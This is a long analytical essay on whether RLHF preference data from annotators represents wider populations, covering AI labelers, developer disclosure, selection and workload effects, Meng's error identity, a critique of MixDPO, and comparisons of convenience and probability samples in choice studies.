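A developer can also give both answers to a language model and ask which is better. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the designers write a set of principles and a model judges which answer fits them better. Coyne notes that the designers' preferences enter through the principles, while the model's interpretation of the words comes from its training text. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles, but a model still makes the individual judgements.

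AI labelers are cheap, and Coyne reports that in early studies, models trained on their judgements scored about as well on benchmarks as models trained on human judgements, or better. Lambert says that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether. Because an AI labeler can also produce any number of judgements, researchers may be tempted to treat them as a large sample.

Suppose 60% of a population would prefer the brief answer to some request, and an AI labeler picks it 90% of the time. A random sample of a thousand people would give an estimate of 60%, plus or minus three percentage points, while a thousand calls to the labeler would give 90%, plus or minus two. A million calls would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would stay at 90%. The answers vary between calls because language models choose their words partly at random, so the variation doesn't show how people differ.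 Treating each batch of calls as a separate person would not help, since the same model produced every batch.

A developer might ask the model to answer as a retired nurse in one call and as a student in the next. This produces more varied answers. However, Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that simulated respondents can match a population's averages while getting its structure wrong, and that they do not reproduce rare answers. Only data from people can show whether the simulation is accurate. Language models also share some biases with human respondents, such as favouring the first option on a list. Showing each pair in both orders can correct for that bias, but repeating the question in the same order won't remove it.

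AI-labelled data can reflect quite specific preferences. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated the answers, using other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the original labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%, slightly worse than chance. The labels therefore seem to encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Human annotators would probably differ in the trade-offs they make, and one could estimate the share of each trade-off with a mixing distribution.

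### What developers disclose

The detailed accounts above date from 2022. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six families of models from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. He asked ten questions about each family, including how the company hired and prepared annotators, where the prompts came from and how many comparisons it collected. He found most of the answers in early papers. Later technical reports and system cards, which companies publish alongside new models, concentrate on benchmark results and new capabilities.

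| Company | Fuller early account | Later documents, up to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT: about 40 contractors, screening tests, instructions, sources of prompts | From GPT-4 to GPT-5, nothing further on who the annotators are or how it selects prompts |
| Anthropic | 2022 paper: crowd platforms, some demographics, most of the comparisons published | For Claude 3 and 4, a statement that several data work platforms engage and manage the workers |
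| Meta | Llama 2: about 1.4 million comparisons, prompts written by annotators, no number of annotators or demographics | For Llama 4, a mention of human data from vendors combined with synthetic data |
| Google | Gemini 1: diversity considered for "certain" data projects, without saying which | For Gemini 1.5, a statement that prompts aim to cover safety policies and uses |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2: annotators ranked several responses, with no account of their selection | For Qwen 2.5, labelling criteria such as truthfulness and conciseness |

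The early accounts have gaps too. Only 19 of the InstructGPT contractors answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Meta described a multi-step test for annotators, but Chalkidis could not tell whether it applied to the people who compared answers or only to those who wrote examples.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, judge reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by the standards of survey research. They argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. They read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, and conclude that RLHF pipelines fall short of survey standards on defining a population, on whether the questions measure what they should, and on how developers aggregate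 and interpret the answers. They also find that developers disclose too little for outsiders to assess whose values a deployed system reflects.

A probability sample would not improve a dataset that extends a company's own judgement, so the developer of such a dataset can fairly say that it never set out to run a survey. That defence is weaker when a company describes its models as aligned with "human values", a phrase Chalkidis found in documents from Anthropic and Alibaba. Coyne warns that a company can make responsibility appear to pass to annotators when it has kept most of the control over their judgements.

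Outsiders can't easily study who supplies these judgements. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has published all of its human preference data along with an account of how it gathered them. Among recent public collections of human comparisons, NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the largest. Data vendors' standard contracts often prohibit buyers from publishing the data. For the latest models, even the proportion of comparisons made by people rather than AI is unknown.

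## What does a mixing distribution fitted to annotators estimate?

A mixing distribution fitted to annotators describes how preferences vary among those annotators, or sometimes only across the judgements they made. How far it differs from the distribution in a wider population depends on who became an annotator and how many judgements each one contributed.

### From the population to the dataset

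Let f(β) be the mixing distribution in the target population, as before. Let s(β) be the probability that a person with taste vector β becomes an annotator, which means hearing about the work, wanting it, passing any tests and staying on. Let m(β) be the average number of comparisons that an annotator with taste β contributes.

In a population of N people, about N f(β) have taste β. Of these, N f(β) s(β) become annotators, and together they supply N f(β) s(β) m(β) comparisons. Dividing by the total number of comparisons gives the distribution of tastes across the dataset:

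g(β) = f(β) s(β) m(β) / ∫ f(b) s(b) m(b) db

The denominator only makes the shares add up to one, so g(β) is proportional to f(β) s(β) m(β). The dataset has the same distribution of tastes as the population only if s(β) m(β) is the same for every taste.

Take the earlier invented population, where 60% of people are type A and lean towards brief answers, and 40% are type B and lean towards thorough ones. Suppose that people who like reading long answers are keener on a job that consists of reading them, and also do better in the hiring test. As a result, 6% of type B people become annotators but only 2% of type A people do. Type B annotators also do twice as much work. For a population of 100,000, this gives:

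| | Type A | Type B | Type B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the population | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| Chance of becoming an annotator | 2% | 6% | |
| Annotators | 1,200 | 2,400 | 67% |
| Comparisons per annotator | 100 | 200 | |
| Comparisons in the dataset | 120,000 | 480,000 | 80% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of type B to type A are 2 to 3 in the population. Selection multiplies them by three and workload by two, so they become 4 to 1 in the dataset.

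This is enough to reverse what a standard reward model learns. If everyone in the population judged one pair, 45% would pick the thorough answer, and a reward model would score the brief answer about 0.19 higher. In the dataset, 64% of the picks go to the thorough answer, so the reward model scores it about 0.57 higher. A developer who trained a chatbot on the scores from the dataset would push it towards long answers, though most of the population prefers short ones.

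The dataset contains no sign of the problem. The same comparisons would come from a population that was 80% type B, with everyone equally likely to be hired and equally hard-working, or from one that was 10% type B, if those people were 36 times as well represented per head as everyone else. The data can identify at most the product of f, s and m, and separating the three requires outside information.

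The choice-based samples discussed earlier are a special case of this formula, but developers have no equivalent of ticket sales from which to learn how many people like thorough answers.

### Counting people or counting comparisons

An analyst can remove the effect of workload by treating each annotator as one observation. The mixed logit likelihood from earlier does this, because each person contributes a single term however many choices they make. If each annotator makes enough comparisons to reveal their type, fitting the model amounts to counting 1,200 people of type A and 2,400 of type B, which puts type B's share at 67%. The target is then proportional to f(β) s(β), so it still depends on selection.

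If the analyst treats every comparison as independent, each comparison gets a term of its own:

log L = Σₙ Σₜ ln ∫ Lₙₜ(β) f(β) dβ

Here f is whatever distribution the analyst is fitting, and a person who makes 200 comparisons contributes 200 terms. Type B supplies 480,000 of the 600,000 terms, so an analyst who knew each type's weight on thoroughness would estimate type B's share at 80%. Liu and colleagues write the standard objective for training a reward model in this form, as an average over comparisons with no index for who made each one. Developers who keep annotator identifiers could use the person-level version, but outsiders often cannot, because identifiers are not reliably available in the datasets open to analysis, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

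The person-level likelihood works less well when people make very few comparisons. A single choice reveals little about someone's type, so the estimate depends more on people who made more choices. Suppose each type A annotator made one comparison and each type B annotator made two. Even with each type's weights known, the person-level estimate of type B's share would be about 79%, barely better than the 80% from counting comparisons. It would be about 68% with 20 and 40 comparisons, and it approaches type B's actual share of annotators, 67%, as the numbers grow. Workload has no effect on the estimate only when each person's choices are enough to identify their taste, or when workload is unrelated to taste.

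Pooled training can be inaccurate even if the annotator pool is representative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons, however many, cannot reliably reveal which answer has the higher average reward across types of people.

### How an agreement test selects on taste

Some selection happens before a developer sees any applicants, because only some people use crowd platforms and want this kind of work. Hiring tests add more selection, since some developers reject candidates whose judgements agree too rarely with their own. When a test includes questions without a correct answer, passing depends partly on the candidate's taste.

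A single test question can greatly change the mix of people hired. Suppose the client prefers thorough answers, and one question offers a brief answer and a thorough one that are equally accurate. With the weights used earlier, type B applicants pick the thorough answer 73% of the time and type A applicants 27% of the time. If applicants must pick the client's preferred answer to pass, type B applicants are 2.7 times as likely to pass, and their share rises from 40% of applicants to 64% of those hired.

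If the test has eight such items and candidates must match the client on at least six, 63% of type B candidates pass but only 0.6% of type A candidates do. More than 98% of the people hired are then type B. Real tests mix questions of taste and fact, so the effect would usually be weaker.

The test has a similar effect on a smooth mixing distribution. In an earlier example, the weight on thoroughness was normally distributed with mean −0.25 and standard deviation 1, so 40% of people preferred the long answer. If everyone took the one-item test, the mean among those who passed would be about +0.21, and 59% of them would prefer the long answer, even though nobody intended to exclude people who like brevity.

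Agreement tests catch people who click at random or misunderstand the task, but they can also reject careful candidates with different tastes, since both groups disagree with the client. This makes the pool look more united than the applicants were. If an analyst later fits a mixing distribution to the pool and finds little variation, part of the reason may be that the developer rejected the people who differed.

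### Why more data does not help

Suppose the developer in the example hires ten annotators by the usual route and learns each one's type exactly. The expected share of type B is 67%, with a margin of error of about 29 percentage points, so a typical confidence interval runs from 38% to 96% and just includes the true population share of 40%. With 3,600 annotators, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points and the interval runs from roughly 65% to 68%. The larger pool gives a more precise estimate of the share among people who get through this hiring process. As an estimate for the population, it is still off by 27 points, and the narrower interval excludes the true share. Meng (2018) calls this the Big Data Paradox in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

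More comparisons from the same annotators do not help either, because they make it clearer which annotators are type A or type B but don't change who is in the sample. Recruiting by a different route can help because it changes s(β), though the developer would still need to know something about how the new route selects people.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, without new data, that stress may shift what annotators reward. They argue that collecting more labels will average out these shifts if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but not if stressful conditions persist and push judgements the same way. Selection on taste also causes a bias that more labels won't remove, but this bias comes from who is in the pool rather than from how annotators feel when they label.

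### Meng's identity

Meng derived an exact expression for the error of a sample average. Let G be the quantity of interest for each person, such as 1 for type B and 0 for type A, and let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The population has N members and the sample has n. Then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of G.

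The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is n/N. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by n/N. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)), and dividing this by n/N gives the square root in the formula.

The identity holds however people entered the sample, but it assumes that the recorded values of G are correct. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size. Other ways of recruiting people don't ensure that ρ is that small.

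Suppose the target population is 250 million adults, of whom 40% are type B, so σ is 0.49. A developer hires 1,000 of them, and the correlation between being hired and being type B is 0.0005. Then

error = 0.0005 × √(249,999,000 / 1,000) × 0.49 = 0.0005 × 500 × 0.49 ≈ 0.12

The estimate of type B's share from the pool is therefore about 52% instead of 40%, an error of about 0.12. A simple random sample of 16 people would have a typical error of the same size (0.49 / √16 ≈ 0.12). For this question, the 1,000 annotators have an effective sample size of 16, meaning they are as informative as a simple random sample of 16 people.

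The size of the correlation means little unless we know what share of the population was hired. In this case, a correlation of only 0.0005 means that type B people are about 1.6 times as likely to be hired. If they were three times as likely, as in the 40-67-80 example, the correlation would be about 0.001, the error 27 points and the effective sample size about 3. In the population of 100,000, where the developer hired 3,600 people, the same threefold difference produces a correlation of about 0.105.

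Using a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that plan to the survey. With that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have estimated Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as a simple random sample of 400.

Meng could estimate this correlation because the election revealed the actual vote shares. Nobody can estimate it from the sample alone, because R equals 1 for everyone in the sample and so does not vary. Developers have no equivalent of an election result for the share of the public that prefers thorough answers, so they have to guess the correlation or collect other data.

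Statisticians disagree about one way of reading the identity. Meng draws from it a "law of large populations": if the correlation is fixed, the error grows with the size of the population, relative to the error of a random sample of the same size. Roderick Little objected in 2023, in a comment that Dominic Ricottone's wiki page *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift* summarises. Little writes the error as

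(1 − n/N) × (average in the sample − average outside it)

The two expressions are always equal, but they suggest that different things stay constant. When the sample is a tiny part of the population, Little's error is the difference between people in the sample and people outside it, regardless of the population's size.

Little's version seems the better guide for annotators, because it is easier to believe that type B people are three times as likely to take the job than that a correlation stays at 0.0005 as the pool grows. If a developer increased the pool from 1,000 to 100,000 and the correlation stayed at 0.0005, the error would fall from 12 points to about 1.2. But if the developer hired the extra people through the same route, type B people would probably remain 1.6 times as likely to be hired, so the correlation would rise tenfold to 0.005 and the error would stay at 12 points.

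The correlation also depends on the question, so, as Meng points out, a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. A pool that badly misrepresents how many people like long answers may give a good estimate of how many prefer metric units, if that preference is unrelated to becoming an annotator.

### What the approximation theorem covers

Papers that bring the mixed logit into reward modelling often cite McFadden and Train's approximation theorem. The theorem does not establish that a flexible enough model will recover the population's tastes, though a reader could take the citation to mean this.

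The theorem starts from the choice probabilities that some random utility model generates, which are the chances that a person with certain recorded characteristics picks each option from each possible set. Under mild conditions, for any tolerance, say one percentage point, there is a mixed logit whose probabilities are within that tolerance of the given ones for every set of options and every combination of characteristics. The theorem covers how well a mixed logit can fit these probabilities, which the user supplies.

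In the example, the annotators' choices follow a mixed logit with 67% type B, and the population's follow one with 40%. The theorem applies to both. With enough data and a suitable model, an analyst who has only the annotators' choices will approximate the annotators' choice probabilities. A more flexible model would match those probabilities more closely but would not bring the estimated share of type B any closer to 40%.

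An analyst could add "is an annotator" to the recorded characteristics, so that the model had separate choice probabilities for annotators and everyone else. The theorem would still guarantee that a good approximation to both sets of probabilities exists, but the dataset would contain no choices from non-annotators with which to estimate theirs.

McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem offers no practical guidance on how many terms an acceptable approximation needs. It also doesn't guarantee that the data can identify the model's parameters, and if they can't, different mixing distributions fit equally well. McFadden and Train add that a mixed logit can be treated simply as a flexible approximation to choice probabilities, without interpreting its random weights as differences in taste. Under that reading, a mixing distribution could fit well without describing even the annotators'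 tastes.

### The "population" in MixDPO

*MixDPO*, a paper from January 2026, shows how easily the language of populations carries over from economics. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO gives each answer an implied score, based on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. It then uses the logit formula, with the difference in scores multiplied by a fixed number, the preference strength. In *MixDPO* this strength varies. If k is the strength and Δr is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, each comparison contributes

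ln ∫ p(k) / (1 + exp(−k Δr)) dk

The training procedure learns the distribution p(k) along with the language model. The paper's introduction to mixed logit describes such coefficients as draws from a "population level distribution".

In the formula, that population consists of comparisons. The integral is inside each comparison's term, so the model draws a new strength for each comparison, and a person who makes 500 comparisons counts as 500 draws. The paper's discussion of limitations describes the strength as each rater's sensitivity, but the formula does not link comparisons by the same rater. In the terms used above, *MixDPO* keeps both s and m.

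The distribution also cannot represent differences like the one between Anna, whose weight on thoroughness is −1, and Ben, whose weight is +1. Both versions tested, lognormal and gamma, allow only positive strengths, so in the model everyone prefers the higher-scoring answer and people differ only in how consistently they pick it. The paper acknowledges that it models disagreement about how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not about what quality is.

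*MixDPO* used three datasets with quite different groups of annotators. According to the paper, one of Anthropic's datasets rests on about 115 crowdworkers. PRISM has over 1,500 participants with recorded backgrounds, and Community Alignment has 3,196 across several languages, though the experiments used only the English part. During training, the learned variance of the strength fell quickly on Anthropic's data and generally stayed higher on the other two. *MixDPO* concludes that its method can measure how diverse the preferences in a dataset are.

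The ordering of the datasets was fairly stable across models, but its cause is uncertain. PRISM and Community Alignment differ from Anthropic's data in their prompts as well as their annotators. Both include, by design, questions about controversial topics and values, on which even a small group would probably disagree.

The strength is also hard to separate from the scores. Suppose half of all comparisons have a strength of 0.5 and half have a strength of 3, and two answers differ in score by 1. The better answer then wins about 79% of the time. A fixed strength of 1 and a score difference of 1.31 would give the same 79%. If each answer appears in only one comparison, both accounts fit the data equally well, so the estimated spread depends partly on the assumed curve and the details of training.

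*MixDPO* has some success as a training method. On PRISM, the gamma version of a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat a baseline without preference training in 62.3% of comparisons, against 51.1% for ordinary DPO, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. On Anthropic's data, the same version did worse than DPO, at 58.2% against 69.3%, while the lognormal version did slightly better. *MixDPO* also tests how well the models matched human choices held out from training. On PRISM, both versions improved on DPO when results were averaged over groups defined by age, education and other characteristics.

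These results support the claim that letting preference strength vary can help a model learn from a given set of comparisons. The held-back choices come from the same datasets as the training data, so they don't test whether the learned distribution describes anyone outside those datasets. The group averages give more weight to groups that supplied few comparisons, but each group still includes only people who took part.

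### What survives selection

Some of a model's findings can remain useful even if selection changes the size of every share. If the annotators belong to the target population, f(β) must be above zero wherever g(β) is, so a developer who finds type B in the pool can conclude that the population contains type B people. This doesn't hold if the annotators live in one country and the target is the adults of another. The finding must also be reliable and reflect taste. As noted earlier, a latent class model may split a pool into two types merely because annotators read the guideline differently.

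The example's 2,400 type B annotators prove only that at least 2,400 such people exist, which is about 0.001% of a country with 250 million adults. Any stronger claim about how common they are requires an assumption about s(β). The later discussion of corrections covers what different assumptions allow.

In a latent class model, the estimated taste vectors can also apply to people outside the pool. If everyone of type B has the same tastes, selection changes how many of them are in the data but not what they like. This does not hold with a smooth mixing distribution, because selection favours some tastes over others all along the curve. The one-item test moved the mean from −0.25 to +0.21.

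Preferences that every type shares are even safer. If types A and B both prefer advice that saves the shirt to advice that ruins it, any mixture of them will too, whether type B makes up 40% of it or 80%. So a developer can rely on its annotators more for rejecting bad answers than for choosing between two good ones, provided that no group with a different view is missing from the pool.

A missing group is the hardest problem to detect. Suppose that 30% of a population want one-line answers and stop reading anything longer. Few of them would take a job reading pages of chatbot text, so suppose they are a hundredth as likely as other people to become annotators. They would make up about 0.4% of the pool on average. A team of 40 annotators would have an 84% chance of including none of them, and a pool of 1,500 would probably include about six, too few for a latent class model to identify as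 a group.

If 40 people drawn at random from a population included nobody with a certain taste, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of the population had it. If nobody among 40 annotators had the taste, one could conclude this only about the kind of people who become annotators. In this example, nearly a third of the population has the missing taste.

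## Do convenience and probability samples give different answers in choice studies?

Researchers can't tell from an annotator pool alone which tastes are missing from it, but they can learn more by putting the same questions to a convenience sample and a probability sample. Economists have done this in surveys about beaches and water quality, and have compared ways of recruiting people for surveys about travel time. The samples often agree on the average value people place on a feature, but not reliably, and quotas for age and sex don't guarantee agreement. There is much less evidence on how tastes vary within each sample.

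### A vote on Oregon's beaches

Hadziomerspahic, Kolstoe and Dundas (2025), in *Cleaning Matters!*, gave the same online questionnaire to two samples of Oregon residents in spring 2022. For the probability sample, they drew 10,000 households at random from a list of addresses and wrote to each one four times. About 10% took part. For the convenience sample, they bought 1,800 completed questionnaires from the opt-in panel of Qualtrics, a survey company, with quotas for age and gender. Only the people who got letters knew the topic before opening the questionnaire, so the address sample may contain a larger share of people who care about beaches.

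Respondents voted on an imaginary ballot measure to add sand to eroding beaches. It would prevent the loss of 10% to 40% of "safe hours", the daylight hours when a beach is wide enough for visitors to keep away from dangerous waves. It would cost each household $10 to $400 a year in tax for 30 years. The version shown to a random half of respondents would also let more owners of seafront homes build sea walls and rock barriers, which Oregon restricts.

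The researchers fitted a logit model to the votes and divided the weight on safe hours by the weight on cost. In the address sample, the ratio was 0.026 / 0.005, or about $5 a year for each 1% of safe hours. Less consistent voting shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so the ratio is easier to compare across samples than the weights are.

Before estimating these values, the researchers cleaned and adjusted the data in three steps. They first removed bots, duplicates and people outside the target population of adult Oregonians. They then removed people who finished in under nine minutes, failed an attention check or rejected the premise of the vote, and estimated separate weights for people who said a feature had little influence on them. Finally, they corrected for people's tendency to promise more money in surveys than they would actually pay. One version of this correction counted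 a yes vote as a no if the respondent was unsure. After the first step, 2,386 panel members and 1,047 people from the address sample remained. The last two steps removed 51% of the panel members and 30% of the address sample, leaving 1,173 and 736 people.

| Value per household per year (95% interval) | Address sample, first layer | Panel, first layer | Address sample, all layers | Panel, all layers |
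|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the loss of 1% of safe hours | −$1 (−4 to 3) | $2 (−2 to 7) | $5 (2 to 9) | $6 (3 to 12) |
| Allowing more sea walls | −$48 (−126 to 22) | −$22 (−131 to 78) | −$29 (−117 to 58) | $90 (−2 to 196) |
| A plan that prevents a 10% loss, with no change on sea walls | $207 (136 to 292) | $407 (298 to 616) | $236 (169 to 340) | $262 (184 to 382) |

With all three layers, the estimated value of safe hours was similar in the two samples, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the intervals are wide enough that one sample's value could be twice the other's. The result also depends on the final correction. When the researchers instead adjusted for whether people thought the survey would influence policy, neither sample's value for safe hours was clearly above zero.

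Only the panel seemed willing to pay for more sea walls, at about $90 a year. Hadziomerspahic and colleagues describe this value as statistically significant, but its 95% interval just includes zero, and the difference between the samples is significant only at the 10% level. They ran eight such tests, each with about a one in ten chance of reaching that level even if the samples did not differ. This is weak evidence that the panel has different views on sea walls, although it may well have them.

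The panel's estimates were also less precise, even though more of its members remained after cleaning. Judging by the interval widths, the researchers would have needed roughly 1,500 to 1,700 cleaned panel responses to match the precision of 736 from the address sample. That would still have been cheaper, because a fully cleaned response cost about $12 from the panel and $46 from the address sample.

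The address sample also has flaws as a benchmark. After cleaning, 71% of its members reported a college degree, compared with 31% of the panel. About 35% of people in the areas where the letters went have a bachelor's degree or more, so the panel was closer to the population on education. The address sample's response rate was also low, so estimates for the whole state depend on assumptions about people who didn't reply. The researchers estimated that a plan to prevent a 10% loss of safe hours would be worth $402 million a year to Oregonians if those people valued it as much as respondents did, but $42 million if they valued it at nothing.

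### Removing carelessness without removing tastes

Careless answers can make people seem willing to pay more than they are. Suppose that 20% of attentive people would vote for a plan costing $400 a year. If 30% of respondents click at random, and so vote yes half the time, support rises to 29%, and an analyst would underestimate how much people mind the cost. This may partly explain why the panel at first seemed to value the plan in the table's last row about twice as much as the address sample did. With all the layers applied, the gap fell from about $201 to $25. The attention check alone removed 729 panel members, compared with 141 people from the address sample.

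Some of the other rules are harder to defend as checks on whether people answered carefully. The researchers dropped people who strongly agreed that they didn't trust the state to protect beaches, or that paying for the plan wasn't the state's responsibility, but a careful reader could hold either view. They also counted anyone who called safe hours only "slightly important" to their vote as having ignored that feature, and 31% of each cleaned sample counted as having ignored it. Some of these people probably skimmed the question, but others may simply not care much about beaches.

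The $5 value therefore describes people who said that safe hours mattered to them. That is reasonable to estimate, but a mixing distribution for all Oregonians must also include people who don't care about them. Developers have the same problem when they reject annotators for disagreeing with them.

Cleaning also reduced the share of panel members who reported having children from 51% to 28%, and parents valued safe hours more than other people did. A change in the panel's estimates after cleaning could therefore come from better answers or from a different mix of people.

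### Three samples in Michigan

Sandstrom (2022), in *Comparing Water Quality Valuation Across Probability and Non-Probability Samples*, compared an address sample of 2,016 people with convenience samples of 1,069 people from Mechanical Turk and 2,986 from Qualtrics. The Mechanical Turk sample is probably the closest match to annotators in this research, because Anthropic recruited many of its early crowdworkers there. Each participant voted once on a plan to improve Michigan's lakes and rivers for a one-off tax of between $65 and $965. The survey described water quality with four scores, each from 0 to 100.

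The Mechanical Turk workers were much younger than the address sample, with 91% under 55 compared with 50%. Their attitudes looked similar, however. The convenience samples' average answers differed from the address sample's by more than ten percentage points on only three of 29 questions about policy and the plan.

Most of the weights in the logit differed significantly across the samples, but many of the dollar values did not:

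| Value of one more point | Address sample | Mechanical Turk | Qualtrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water clarity | $11 | $11 | $11 |
| Safety for contact with the water | $9 | $21 | $14 |
| Game fish | $13 | $14 | $2 |
| Other wildlife | $11 | $20 | $9 |
| All four (sum) | $45 | $65 | $35 |

Testing each feature separately can make samples look more alike than they are, because differences that are not statistically significant individually can add up. When Sandstrom estimated the value of plans that raised all four scores together, the Mechanical Turk sample's values were significantly higher than the address sample's for every size of improvement. The Qualtrics sample's values were higher than the address sample's for improvements of up to about 13 points and lower for improvements of 21 points or more.

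Carelessness does not easily explain the high values on Mechanical Turk. Random clicking would have pushed the weights towards zero, but these workers gave more weight to cost than the address sample did, and at least as much to each quality score. They seem to have voted at least as consistently as the address sample, so the gap probably reflects what they wanted or what they were willing to promise in a hypothetical vote.

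Weighting the samples to match the census on gender, education, children, income and age didn't change the overall pattern. One reason may be that the same characteristic was associated with different votes in different samples. Mechanical Turk workers with children were more likely to support the plan than those without, but having children made no clear difference in the other two samples. Weighting parents to their share of the population cannot correct the result if parents who work on Mechanical Turk have different preferences from other parents.

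Weighting worked better in *Hypothetical bias mitigation in representative and convenience samples* (Penn, Petrolia and Fannin, 2023), which estimated how much residents around the Gulf of Mexico would pay for information about beach conditions. With weights, a convenience sample and a probability sample gave similar average values. But the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the models for the two samples were equivalent, because different characteristics helped to explain the answers in each. The averages could therefore differ in a population with a different mix of people. Of the four older stated-preference studies that Sandstrom cites, two found similar preferences across samples and two found different ones.

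### When the survey measures the value of time

Survey panels pay small sums for people's time, so they may attract people who put a low value on it. This matters for transport studies that estimate how much travellers would pay for a faster journey. Halse, Flügel and colleagues (2022), in *A minute of your time*, describe a Dutch survey from 2009 that paid members of an opt-in panel the equivalent of €1.50 for 15 to 20 minutes, or about €4.50 to €6 an hour. The estimated values of travel time were so low that researchers repeated the survey in 2011 with travellers recruited during their journeys.

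In simple models, the panel's values were typically 40% to 60% of those from the recruited travellers. Adjusting for socio-economic differences closed little of the gap. More detailed models, which accounted for people's usual journeys and the size of the savings on offer, reduced the gap to between 10% and 20%. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences in the trips and choices being compared.

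The 2011 survey also asked the recruited travellers whether they belonged to an internet panel. Among commuters, panel members valued their time about 20% less than non-members did. Among business travellers the gap was 13%, and for other kinds of trip there was no difference. The groups were small, with 70 panel members among the commuters, but everyone had come through the same kind of recruitment in the same year.

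Halse and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in Norway, surveying 7,160 people recruited from an internet panel, an email register run by a subsidiary of the postal service, and public transport. None of these was strictly a probability sample, and only 2.7% of the people emailed from the register took part. Panel members again put a significantly lower value on time, including those recruited through another route. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for different sets of characteristics. This looks like selection on taste, since a low value of time makes someone more willing to join a panel and less willing to pay for a faster train.

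Where people answered also mattered. Respondents who took the survey while travelling put a higher value on saving time than those who answered at home or at work, perhaps because the discomfort of the journey was fresh in their minds. Similarly, an annotator judging an answer to a stranger's question may feel less urgency than the person who asked it.

Panel members put a lower value on travel time than other people, while Mechanical Turk workers put a higher value on clean water. So no single adjustment for convenience sampling would correct both results.

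### Professional respondents

Some panel members answer so many surveys that researchers call them professional respondents and worry that they rush through for the money. Sandorf, Persson and Broberg (2020), in *Using an Integrated Choice and Latent Variable Model*, studied 2,014 members of a Swedish panel that recruits at random and doesn't let people sign themselves up. Even so, these members had completed an average of 199 surveys each, and one had completed 823.

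The respondents made eight choices between electricity contracts that compensated them for limits on their power use. The researchers combined a mixed logit with the panel's records of how often and for how long each person had taken surveys. They found two kinds of professional respondents: "hyperactive" ones, who answered many surveys a month and finished most of those they started, and "experienced" ones, who had belonged to the panel for years and completed many surveys in total.

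Hyperactive respondents chose less consistently and experienced ones more consistently, but both effects were modest. A person one unit higher on the hyperactivity scale, which is about one standard deviation among people of similar background, had weights about 11% smaller. If Anna from the earlier example were one unit more hyperactive, her chance of picking the brief answer would fall from 73% to about 71%. Long experience with surveys is therefore not a good reason to exclude someone, though taking very many surveys a month may justify a closer look.

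Sandorf and colleagues report that ignoring differences in how consistently people answer led them to underestimate the compensation people wanted and to find a wider spread across people. Some of the spread in a mixing distribution can therefore come from these differences. Hyperactivity was almost unrelated to the time people spent on the survey or the effort they reported, so screening out fast answers would not necessarily remove hyperactive respondents.

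Careful respondents can still be unrepresentative. Halse and colleagues cite research in which experienced panel members, who often said they took part for the money, gave answers at least as good as other members'. Some commuters might read every question closely and still place a lower value on an hour than most passengers do. Attention checks would correctly keep them in the data, but their answers would still make the estimated value of time too low for passengers in general.

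### Averages and whole distributions

None of these studies establishes whether a convenience sample and a probability sample have the same mixing distribution. Hadziomerspahic and colleagues compare what they call distributions of willingness to pay, but these show how uncertain an average is. They were produced by taking 10,000 random draws from the margin of error around the estimated weights. With a large enough sample, such a distribution would shrink to a point, however much people disagreed. Two samples could both average $5 for 1% of safe hours even if everyone in one would pay $5, while half of the other would pay nothing and half would pay $10.

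The Oregon researchers fit mixed logits as a check. With all three layers of cleaning, the weight on safe hours had a mean of 0.087 and a standard deviation of 0.119 in the address sample, against 0.166 and 0.268 in the panel. If the weights are normally distributed, about 77% of the address sample and 73% of the panel put a positive value on safe hours, among people who said safe hours had influenced their vote. This similarity is weak evidence that the samples agree, because the standard error of the panel's standard deviation was 0.280. The data are consistent with a panel whose members all weigh safe hours the same, and also with one whose members vary far more than the address sample. The researchers' latent class models gave some hints that unobserved tastes differed between the samples, but these estimates were also imprecise.

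In Michigan, most of Sandstrom's mixed logit and latent class models did not converge: the software could not settle on a best estimate. Those that did converge showed almost no significant variation in tastes. Sandstrom calls the results inconclusive and suggests that tastes may not have varied much or that the data were inadequate.

The design of the surveys probably contributed. Each respondent in the Oregon and Michigan surveys voted only once, which reveals little about individual tastes. The Swedish survey collected eight choices per person, enough to estimate a mixing distribution, but it covered only one panel, so there was no second sample for comparison.

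### From survey panels to annotators

We can't apply the size of these differences to annotators, because survey respondents choose for themselves, without the hiring tests and client guidelines that many annotators face. We also can't use the Oregon or Michigan results to estimate how many people like long chatbot answers.

The evidence undermines the assumption that recruitment can be ignored once a sample has the right ages and incomes. It also suggests that if annotators, like panel members, value their time less, they may be more patient with long answers than users are. But annotators paid by the task could instead be less patient, since they have a reason to prefer answers that are quick to read. None of these studies tested either possibility.

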